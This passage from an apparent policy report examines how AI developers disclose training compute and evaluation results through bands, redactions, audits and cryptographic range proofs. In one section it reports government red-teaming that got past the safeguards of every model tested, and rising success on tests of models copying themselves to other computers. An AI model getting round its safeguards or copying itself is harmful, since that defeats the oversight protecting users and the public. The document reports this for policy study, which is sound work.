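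The Act gives companies a reason to report results less precisely than they could, because a developer must justify a redaction but not a vague summary. California could fix this by requiring developers to say where and why they replaced an exact result with a range or a tier.

### Who sees the full version

California officials don't automatically receive the unredacted documents. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

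From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about these incidents. Anonymity may be weak because there are so few large developers, and each can subtract its own incidents from the total. News coverage of an incident could also identify the company involved.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have given the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to a developer's safety protocol, with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

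Anthropic's voluntary rules for its Risk Reports, which cover its models' overall risks, specify who reads them more precisely than California's law does. At least 200 employees must see the unredacted version. All staff with regular clearance had access to it until July 2026, but they now receive a minimally redacted version. Anthropic said some sensitive information needed tighter limits as the company grew. It discloses each redaction in the public version and aims to give a brief reason.

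Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions and others on the thresholds that had changed. It refers to one of the models it assesses only as "Model 2". This is probably an unreleased model, in which case competitors can learn from the name that it exists, but not when it might come out.

Anthropic must give an outside reviewer a nearly complete version of a report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to assess the risk. The company's leaders or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, decide whether the public version omits such information. The trust can also request a review at any time. So the dispute over Mythos 5.2's tier is partly about whether an outsider has to see the nearly complete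 version.

A reviewer who sees the unredacted text can publish disagreements with Anthropic's conclusions and assess whether the redactions were reasonable, but may not disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. This lets someone independent check Anthropic's reasoning without revealing those details to competitors.

Google makes a looser promise to officials. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to share relevant information with governments. The information may include test results and plans for reducing the risk, subject to confidentiality.

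Unlike California and New York, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Its law, SB 315, is the first in any state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The value of these audits will depend on what the auditors examine. Anthropic already commissions a roughly yearly outside review of whether it has followed its own policy, but that review covers procedure, not "substantive outcomes". An auditor with the same scope could confirm that a company ran its biology tests on time without assessing whether 3 out of 10 was a safe score.

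To question the tier itself, an auditor would need more information and probably access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest level, they can only query the model and receive minimal information about it. At the middle level, they get limited access to its internal workings and substantial information, and at the highest, they get full access and comprehensive information.

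Giving evaluators more access makes them less likely to miss a dangerous capability, but it also exposes more of a developer's secrets. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies could inadvertently carry knowledge from one to another. They suggest borrowing safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised document rooms and access only to the information each evaluator needs.

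## What developers volunteer and what outsiders can estimate

A band protects a developer only if the developer hasn't published the exact figure elsewhere and rivals can't estimate it closely from other evidence. Most leading developers now publish very little about training compute, and outside estimates are rough, so a band can still hide a good deal. It can hide much less about a released model's performance, because anyone with access can test the model.

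### What companies publish by choice

Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, based at Stanford University, has scored AI developers on what they disclose. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. The researchers invited 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two researchers scored each indicator independently, and the companies could then correct or add to the record.

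The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025. The drop probably overstates how much companies changed, because the researchers also changed the test. They kept only 9 of the old indicators unchanged, made several others stricter and scored a different set of companies. But seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse in 2025, and some had stopped publishing facts they used to disclose.

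Only IBM and Writer, which both sell AI mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute used in their final training run. Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI scored zero on all nine compute indicators. IBM put the cost of its final pre-training run at $2 million, and Writer said it had spent about $6 million on compute, so both runs were fairly small. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most compute.

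The 2025 edition seems to be the latest, since the project's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists nothing newer. Its scores predate most of the EU's public summaries of training data, which Wan and colleagues expected to raise later scores.

### Vaguer answers about hardware

The index either awards a point or withholds it, so a change in precision may not affect the score. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs said it had trained its Jurassic-2 model on "768 NVIDIA A100s and 2048 TPUv4s". In 2025 it said it had trained Jamba on about 1,500 processors, with "roughly a 60:40 split Nvidia to Google". AI21 did not lose a point for the vaguer wording. The two answers describe different models, so AI21 was not making a number it had already published less precise.

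The first answer lets a reader look up each chip's speed and work out that the hardware could perform up to 8 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The second implies about 900 Nvidia chips and 600 from Google. But the Nvidia chips were a mixture of A100s and H100s, and AI21 didn't give the proportions. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, so the combined peak speed of all the chips could be from about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ to 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, a 2.4-fold range.

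AI21 also stopped publishing its total training compute, which matters more because a rival that knew this figure had little need to study the hardware. In 2024 the company had reported 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP and an energy use range of 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours.

Meta's answers show that a lower transparency score doesn't always mean that rivals learn less. In 2024 Meta reported to the index that it had used 16,000 A100s. In 2025 it gave the total chip time for its Llama 4 models, 7.38 million hours on H100s, but not the number of chips. Wan and colleagues counted this as a step backwards. But readers can't estimate compute well from the number of chips unless they also know how long the chips ran, whereas chip-hours combine the two. If the H100s ran at 30% to 50% of their peak speed, Meta's figure implies 0.8 to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the models together, which is about as precise as a number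 rounded to one significant figure.

### Google's reason for withholding the number

Google told the index that it endorses a common method of counting training compute but doesn't publish the result. The method comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Google helped found. The forum's *Issue Brief* advises developers to leave some compute out of the count, for example discarded versions of a model and operations repeated only to save memory.

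Google told Wan and colleagues that specific FLOP figures "along with parameters, could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". It was concerned that these figures could be combined with details of the model's architecture and a summary of its training data. It also said that exact figures might help "bad actors" to reverse-engineer its models and find security vulnerabilities.

The concern about competitors is reasonable, because they could work out the number of training tokens from exact compute and parameter figures. But that only justifies withholding exact figures, and Google doesn't explain in its statement why it couldn't publish an order of magnitude. The security argument is weaker, because Google doesn't say how disclosing total compute would expose a vulnerability.

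Readers can also combine bands without learning much. In its EU summary for Gemini 3 Pro, Google reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text data. If Google also reported training compute between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, a reader could conclude that the model had fewer than about 1.7 trillion active parameters, which a rival could probably have guessed already.

### Estimating a secret training run

When a developer publishes no compute figure, outsiders can try to estimate it. The research group Epoch AI does this for a public database of more than 3,700 models, which it last updated on November 24, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three methods:

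- **Hardware and time.** Convert chip-days into FLOP, as the AI Office can with the EU form. OpenAI said that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 chip-days on V100s. Epoch AI assumed that the chips achieved 30% of their peak of 125 trillion operations a second, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.
- **Parameters and data.** Apply the rule of six operations per parameter per token, counting repeated passes through the data. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has enough information, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about how efficiently the chips ran.
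- **Benchmark results.** For each of many tests, fit a curve through the scores of models whose compute is known. Then use the curves to find how much compute a model with the secret model's scores would probably have needed.

The benchmark method is useful when a developer has published almost nothing except a product. But it assumes the developer turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the developers it is compared with. If a developer has found a much better training method, the estimate of its compute will be too high. To reduce this problem for leading models from 2024, Epoch AI compared them only with models roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or more efficient.

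Benchmarks for image and video models are less standardised, so when Epoch AI searched for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, it judged image and video models by how much users liked their output and how much computing power their developers had. Across all types of model, it counted 33 that had probably reached that level, which is also the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Outsiders can also use financial documents. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their listing documents gave their spending on compute for research and development. Epoch AI compared that spending with the estimated cost of the companies' final training runs. A developer that keeps its FLOP figures secret may still have to tell investors a good deal about its computing budget.

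Outsiders can sometimes estimate how a developer divided its compute. Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, yet greatly improved o1's results on science and mathematics tests. A band for total compute wouldn't reveal this split, which may interest a rival more than the total.

Estimates are harder for small models. Epoch AI warns that models with less compute are less likely to be publicly documented or to meet its criteria for inclusion. Official reports would therefore add most to public knowledge of obscure models and of the largest secret ones.

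### How a band compares with an estimate

Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they might be. Each grade has a 90% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. For "Confident" estimates, that range is within a factor of 3 of the estimate in either direction, so its top is about ten times its bottom, which is as wide as a tenfold compute band. The other two grades are far less precise.

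The last two columns of this table are illustrative calculations, not Epoch AI's. One shows how likely an estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is to be in the right tenfold band. The other shows how much of a rival's uncertainty an official tenfold band would remove, on average, if the rival knew only Epoch AI's range.

| Grade | Possible error either way | Top of range divided by bottom | Chance that the true value is between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ | Uncertainty removed by an official band |
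|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | About 10 | About 90% | 33% |
| Likely | 10 times | 100 | About 60% | 58% |
| Speculative | 31 times | About 1,000 | About 40% | 70% |

The chances hold if errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The last column is an average over every possible position of the band's edges, with all values within the range equally likely on that scale.

Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, as an example of a "Speculative" estimate, because Epoch had only secondhand reports about the hardware and training time. With that grade, an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cover a range from 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶. The model could be well below the EU's threshold or well above California's, which is ten times higher.

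Developers of newer proprietary models often reveal no more than OpenAI did about GPT-4. Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 no points for compute. The public could therefore learn much more about such models from a tenfold band.

The grades may make the compute estimates look worse than they are. Epoch AI gives each model a single grade for compute, parameters and data size, based on whichever is least certain. A model with a good compute estimate could be graded "Speculative" because nobody knows how much data it used.

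### Scores for models that anyone can test

Companies are much more willing to publish performance than compute, since good scores help sell a model. According to Wan and colleagues, 12 of the 13 companies in the transparency index published capability results, but only four reported risk test results when they released their models.

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can run their own tests. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale even if they weren't all tested on the same ones. A developer that reported a released model's general performance as a band would hide almost nothing, because a rival could pay for access and measure it.

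Reporting performance in bands is therefore useful mainly before release, when only the developer and its chosen testers have the results. The bands protect the developer only while it keeps the model private.

Dangerous capabilities are a partial exception. A public model may refuse to answer questions about making a virus, so an outsider who tests it normally will underestimate what it knows. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that the answers it got this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. A determined rival could probably do the same, though doing so would break the developer's rules.

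### Test results without company names

AISI had previously shared its test results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The public report gives readers combined findings from two years of tests on more than 30 systems, but it does not label individual models or companies, so readers cannot tell which ones produced a given result. Many of its charts show only the best result achieved by each date.

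Ranges work well for showing how fast AI is improving. Between early 2023 and summer 2025, for example, the best success rate on simplified tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers rose from under 5% to over 60%. An official deciding whether governments need to prepare for models that can do this doesn't have to know which company's model scored highest.

Customers choosing a model need to know which ones have weak safeguards. In one comparison, AI Security Institute experts took 10 minutes to get around one system's biological safeguards and more than seven hours to get around those of another, released six months later. The institute's report calls them Model A and Model B, so someone who runs a public chatbot would want to avoid the first but can't tell from the report which one it is. The anonymity protects the company with weak safeguards and denies the other company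 credit for its better ones.

The anonymity may also be easy to undo. AISI's charts plot results by the model's release date, and only a few companies release frontier models, so a reader with a list of releases may be able to identify some of the models. Another chart plots models' persuasiveness against their training compute. For proprietary models, AISI used Epoch AI's public compute estimates, so a reader could identify a model from its position on the compute axis.

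The AI Security Institute (AISI) said it aimed to publish regular editions of its trends report, but its list of posts up to October 26, 2026 contains no second one. AISI evidently doesn't think every result needs to be anonymous, since it often names models in separate reports. In 2024 it named OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in 2026 it named Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra.

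In July 2026 it also reported a capability gap as a range of months, finding that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Such a range is easy for officials to understand and doesn't reveal how either group trained its models. But it could be a bad choice for unreleased models, because it would reveal the distance between rivals, which is what matters in the race models discussed earlier.

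### Would an official band confirm a rival's guess?

A developer might object that outside estimates are only guesses, and that an official report would confirm them even if it gave only a band. This objection is serious for the most secretive developers. A rival with a "Speculative" estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP should think there is only about a 40% chance that the true figure is between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. If the developer published that range as its band, the rival would be certain. A rival with a "Confident" estimate would already be about 90% sure, so it would learn little from the band.

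The table probably exaggerates the problem, because rivals know more than Epoch AI. They train similar models, buy chips from the same suppliers and hire each other's staff. But nobody outside these companies knows how good their estimates are, so a regulator can't assume that rivals would learn nothing from a tenfold band.

A developer that files under California's law has already confirmed to rivals that it passed 10²⁶ operations, so reporting a band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ would add only the upper limit.

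One developer's band could also reveal a little about other developers' models. The benchmark method depends on models whose compute is known, and an official band would give Epoch AI a rough new point for its curves. Its estimates for similar models from other companies might then improve, even if those companies had published nothing.

Confirmation can still be useful. AISI's reliance on Epoch AI's figures shows that even a government institute that tests models before release may have no better numbers to publish. Some guesses are also wrong, and if rivals believe a developer used ten times as much compute as it did, they may hurry to catch up with a lead that doesn't exist, as the United States did when it overestimated Soviet missile production. A band could correct an error that large without revealing the exact figure.

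The objection also applies only to bands that rivals can see. If a developer reports its band confidentially to a regulator, rivals can't use it to confirm their guesses. The developer then chooses between giving the regulator a band and giving it the exact figure, and the quality of outside estimates has little bearing on that choice.

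## Choosing and checking bands for training compute

A regulator that wants developers to report training compute in bands has to choose the bands' width and edges, when developers report, and who checks the reports. A simple starting scheme sets band edges at every power of ten from 10²² to 10³⁰ FLOP and has each developer report the band of its largest training run. The highest bands would be empty at first, but including them does no harm and avoids an open-ended top band.

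### How wide to make them

Bands show that one developer leads another only if an edge lies between them. Suppose the leader has used r times as much compute as the follower, each band's top is w times its bottom, and developers' positions are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The chance that the two report different bands is then

ln r / ln w

as long as r is smaller than w. A lead of w or more always shows.

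| Leader's compute divided by follower's | Chance that it shows in tenfold bands | Chance that it shows in threefold bands |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 8% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 37% |
| 2 | 30% | 63% |
| 3 | 48% | 100% |
| 5 | 70% | 100% |

The same percentages apply to one developer's successive models. If each new model uses five times the compute of the last, it lands in a higher tenfold band 70% of the time.

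Real models are spread somewhat unevenly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) describes a heavy-tailed pattern since 2010, with a few models near the largest training run of their time and many far below it. In a typical year, about three notable models used more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Suppose we compare pairs of models in which one used twice the compute of the other. If the trailing model were three times as likely to be at the bottom of a tenfold band as at the top, the leading model would land in a higher band about 20% of the time, instead of the 30% expected from an even spread.

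Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large models gives a rough idea of what tenfold bands would have hidden. Of the 25 models with numerical estimates at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, 23 fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. An extra edge at 3 × 10²⁵ would have split those 23 into groups of 13 and 10.

Rivals also learn more from narrower bands. If a rival's own estimate spans a factor of ten, a tenfold band removes 33% of the uncertainty on average, and a roughly threefold band removes 58%. Narrower bands are also harder to check. Methods of calculating compute differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so a run within that factor of a band's edge could fall on either side of it. About 29% of positions in a tenfold band are that close to an edge, compared with about 60% in a threefold band. A tenfold band therefore looks like the better choice when rivals will see it.

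### How long a developer stays in one band

If a developer's compute grows by a factor of g each year, it stays in a band for

ln w / ln g

years. At fourfold growth, a tenfold band lasts 1.7 years, which is the 20 months used earlier for the frontier. The newest estimate is higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four to six.

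| Growth a year | Where the rate comes from | Years in a tenfold band | Years in a threefold band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | Top of Epoch AI's interval | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 times | Epoch AI's estimate | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 times | Bottom of the interval | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 3.6 times | Same trend, if training runs stop getting longer | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 2.5 times | Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5 | 1.2 |

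The last two rows are slower cases that could become realistic. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. It sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow 3.6 times a year instead of 5 (5 divided by 1.4), which is the figure in the table. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, but the computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5 times a year. If training compute could grow no faster than that, a tenfold band would last two and a half years.

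The duration and width formulas are consistent. At fivefold annual growth, compute doubles every 5.2 months, so a developer with a steady twofold lead enters each new band 5.2 months before its follower. Each band takes 17 months to cross, so the two developers report different bands 30% of the time.

The scheme also needs plenty of bands above today's largest runs. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the frontier grows fivefold a year, it would reach 10³⁰ FLOP less than five years after that run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. At the median forecasts of 165 and 81, a top band of "more than 10²⁶" would hold about half of the models above the EU's threshold.

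### What the date of a change gives away

When a steadily growing figure crosses from one band into the next, it equals the boundary between them. Anyone who learns the date of the crossing therefore learns the exact figure for that day, however wide the bands are.

Suppose the 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP run from the earlier example lasts 90 days at a constant speed. It passes 10²⁵ FLOP after 37.5 days. A rival that knows when the run started and ended, and hears about the crossing immediately, can multiply 10²⁵ FLOP by 90/37.5 to get the exact total.

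A short reporting delay does little to hide a run's total compute. If a notice triggered by crossing the threshold reached the European Commission on day 44, within the EU's two-week deadline, the run must have crossed between days 30 and 44, which puts the total between 2.0 and 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That removes 83% of the uncertainty in a tenfold band. Rivals would benefit only if someone published the date, and a notice sent before training starts gives little information about the run's speed.

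Fixed reporting dates reduce the problem for published bands. Suppose a developer's largest run grows smoothly by a factor of five each year, a rival knows this, and the developer moves from the band below 10²⁶ to the band above it in its latest report.

| How often developers report | Possible value on the reporting date (10²⁶ FLOP) | Uncertainty removed from the tenfold band |
|---|---|---|
| At the moment of crossing | 1 | 100% |
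| Every three months | 1 to 1.5 | 83% |
| Every six months | 1 to 2.2 | 65% |
| Every year | 1 to 5 | 30% |

Staying in the same band is informative too. If the developer reports 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ two years in a row, its compute was at least 10²⁵ in the first year and has since grown fivefold. It must therefore now be between 5 and 10 × 10²⁵. That removes 70% of the uncertainty, more than a change of band does.

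These figures exaggerate what rivals could learn in practice, because a developer's training compute grows in jumps and may not follow the industry's trend. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. This spending covers more than training, but it suggests that developers grow at different rates. If a rival knows only that a developer's compute grew between twofold and tenfold in a year, it learns nothing from a change of band except the new band. If two reports a year apart fall in the same band, the rival can narrow the later figure only to between 2 and 10 × 10²⁵.

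*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register models before deployment and confirm or update each entry twice a year. The registry would be confidential, so frequent updates would do less harm than they would in public. A regulator could collect prompt, exact notices in confidence and publish bands once a year. But developers would then wait longer to learn that a rival had sped up, which can make it harder for them to hold each other to a slower pace.

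### Where to put the edges

Bands should have an edge at every compute threshold where a legal duty begins. Edges at powers of ten match the thresholds in the EU and California, and many that researchers have proposed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which give thresholds. Those four set limits on total training compute that are all powers of ten, from 10²², above which one proposal would require licensing or monitoring, to 10²⁷, above which two would ban training.

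The thresholds may change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that experts and EU governments have urged the European Commission to update its threshold, which dates from 2023, but that as of April the Commission had not committed to an update. If the threshold moved to 3 × 10²⁵, the bands would need an extra edge there, and the regulator could then switch to steps of 1, 3, 10 and 30 times 10²⁵. Strict threefold steps would run 1, 3, 9 and 27 times 10²⁵ and miss California's threshold.

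One drawback of placing a band edge on a legal threshold is that developers have a reason to stop just below it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) quotes a warning that a FLOP threshold rewards developers for keeping models under it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous". Economists call this clustering of cases on the favourable side of a line "bunching".

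The best-documented parallel is in car regulation. In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) studied American fuel-economy rules with "notches", points where a tiny change in a car's rating abruptly changes how the rules treat it. They found that carmakers manipulated ratings precisely enough to land just on the better side of a notch, both for the Gas Guzzler Tax and for mandatory fuel-economy labels.

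The finding about labels matters more for bands because labels, unlike tax thresholds, only inform buyers. If a label rounds fuel economy to the nearest whole mile per gallon, a car rated at 23.5 appears as 24 and one at 23.4 as 23, so a carmaker can gain a whole mile per gallon on the label by improving the car by a tenth. Compute bands could cause similar bunching even at edges with no legal meaning. At those edges, a developer might aim for the higher band if it thinks that would impress investors or customers.

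A developer whose planned training run is slightly above a compute threshold can get below it with a small cut. With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer that planned to use 1.05 × 10²⁵ can stop at 0.99 × 10²⁵ by giving up about 6% of its compute, roughly what frontier training compute grows by in two weeks. A developer that planned 2.4 × 10²⁵ would have to give up nearly 60%, or more than six months of growth. Bunching just below the threshold is therefore likely mainly among developers whose plans were already close to it, and much less likely among the largest developers, whose runs are far above it.

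Some developers could stay under the threshold without using less compute, because the EU's 30% margin for estimates leaves room to choose a calculation that comes out just below it. A developer can also train with less compute and let the finished model use more when it answers. *Beyond Training* found that every existing threshold regime it reviewed attaches duties to training compute but not to this later use, so the report leaves out any compute that a developer shifts there.

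No study seems to have measured bunching at an AI compute threshold, and public estimates are too rough to measure it. Epoch AI's 2025 list includes six models between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, but it counts only models that probably reached the threshold, and another 22 might have. When Epoch AI tested estimates based on benchmark scores against models with known compute, they were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is far too imprecise to distinguish 0.95 × 10²⁵ from 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

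A regulator with exact figures could check whether training runs bunch just below 10²⁵ FLOP by comparing the number between 0.8 and 1.0 × 10²⁵ with the number between 1.0 and 1.25 × 10²⁵, two ranges of equal width on a logarithmic scale. For years it would have too few runs to be sure. Even if developers weren't avoiding the threshold, eight or more out of ten runs in these ranges would fall below it by chance about 5% of the time.

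In the meantime, requiring developers to confidentially report exact figures for runs near a threshold would also discourage bunching. If the rule covered runs from about 0.7 to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, developers would have little reason to stay below that range, because they would avoid only some paperwork.

### Can bands persuade more developers to report?

Some developers publish nothing about compute but might be more willing to report a band. The economics of product certification offers an argument for this. Certifiers often measure quality exactly but publish only "pass". Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) showed in *Coarse Grades* that vaguer grades can leave the public better informed, because more firms agree to be graded.

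In their model, each firm knows its own quality, a number between 0 and 1, and decides whether to pay a fixed cost c for certification. Buyers then estimate the firm's quality from its grade, or from its lack of one. The certifier wants to minimize the average squared error of those estimates.

Suppose all qualities are equally likely, certification costs c, and the certifier publishes exact scores. If the firms below some level x stay out, buyers estimate the quality of an uncertified firm at x/2. The firm at x is indifferent between applying and staying out when x − c = x/2, so x = 2c. If certification costs 0.4, only firms above 0.8 apply. A firm at 0.6 would gain 0.2 by revealing its score, less than the 0.4 it would pay.

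With a single passing grade for everyone above 0.5, buyers estimate a certified firm's quality at 0.75 and an uncertified one's at 0.25. Passing raises a firm's estimated quality by 0.5, so every firm above the threshold applies. A third scheme, which Harbaugh and Rasmusen call "honors" grading, gives middling firms a passing grade and publishes exact scores for the best.

| Scheme at a cost of 0.4 | Firms that apply | Average squared error |
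|---|---|---|
| No certification | None | 0.083 |
| Exact scores | Top 20% | 0.043 |
| Pass or fail | Top 50% | 0.021 |
| Pass above 0.4, exact scores above 0.8 | Top 60% | 0.011 |

In this example, pass-fail grading beats exact scores only when certification costs more than about 0.31. But Harbaugh and Rasmusen proved that giving everyone exact scores is never the best scheme if certification costs anything. The best scheme is either pass-fail or honors, unless buyers already have different expectations of different firms, in which case several coarse grades can sometimes be best.

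The argument fails when reporting is compulsory, because vaguer grades then lose information without bringing in more firms. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only 5 of 174 voluntary environmental labels from OECD countries gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five compulsory labels gave fine or exact grades. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label shows how much energy an appliance uses. The argument also fails when outsiders can measure quality without the firm's help, as they can with a released model's general performance.

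So it gives a regulator no reason to accept bands under a law that makes documentation compulsory, such as the EU AI Act. The argument for bands there has to be that they keep information from competitors.

The model doesn't fit training compute well, even when reports are voluntary. In the model, the best firms are the keenest to be graded, because buyers think less of a firm that stays silent. But the developers thought to have used the most compute are the most secretive, and customers don't seem to punish them for it. The model also assumes that being graded costs a firm the same however precise the grade is, whereas a developer's main loss from reporting is what rivals learn, and they learn less from a wider band. That is a separate reason to expect bands to attract more reports. It is also a reason not to copy the honors scheme, which would publish exact figures for the developers with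 the most to lose. The original argument fits voluntary safety tests better, since a middling developer might accept a "pass" but not a published score of 61 out of 100.

### Checking the band

The simplest check is to let an auditor see the exact figure. The auditor can compare the developer's chip records with its parameter and token counts, ask about synthetic data and abandoned runs, and then state publicly that the band is right. The drawback is that one more person knows the figure.

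Cryptography offers a way to prove that a number is in a band without showing it to anyone. The developer first publishes a commitment, the mathematical equivalent of a sealed envelope. One common form is

C = gˣ · hˢ

where x is the secret number, s is a random number that the developer also keeps secret, and g and h are public elements of a large mathematical group. Because s is random, nobody can work out x from C. As long as the developer doesn't know which power of g equals h, it also can't switch to a different x later. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their numbers.

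A range proof then shows that x lies between two limits. For the run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, let x count units of 10²³, so that x is 240 and the band from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ runs from 100 to 999. One simple version works like this:

1. The developer publishes C, its commitment to 240.
2. Anyone can divide C by g¹⁰⁰, which gives a commitment to x − 100. The developer knows that this is 140, but readers don't.
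3. The developer writes 140 as ten binary digits, 0010001100, and commits to each one separately. It proves that each is either 0 or 1 without revealing which, and that together they make up the number in step 2.
4. Ten binary digits can represent only the numbers from 0 to 1,023. So x − 100 can't be negative, and x must be at least 100.
5. The developer does the same for 999 − x, which is 759. This proves that x is at most 999.

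The proof shows a reader that the committed number is in the band and reveals nothing else about it. It can't show that the number is true. If the developer used 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it could still commit to 240 and produce a valid proof that 240 lies between 100 and 999. The proof also doesn't show that the developer counted its synthetic data or disclosed its largest run.

Someone therefore has to check the number against the chips actually used. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring cloud providers as well as developers to report training compute. A cloud provider knows how many chip-hours it sold, so it could confirm the figure behind a commitment and sign it. A developer that owns its data centres would need an auditor. In either case, someone outside the developer has enough information to work out the figure, which the range proof was supposed to prevent.

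The combination is still useful because the auditor only has to sign the commitment once. If the EU raised its threshold to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer could use the same commitment to prove that its run was below the new threshold. It could also prove different claims to different readers, although readers who shared what they had learned could narrow the range. For example, proofs that a run was above 10²⁵ and below 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would together leave only a threefold band. For a single band reported once a year, a signed letter from the auditor serves the same purpose and is much simpler.

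Range proofs would be most attractive in an agreement between rival governments, neither of which would want the other's inspectors to see its exact figures. They would also be hardest to rely on there, because each government would have to trust whoever checked the other's figure before it was cryptographically committed.
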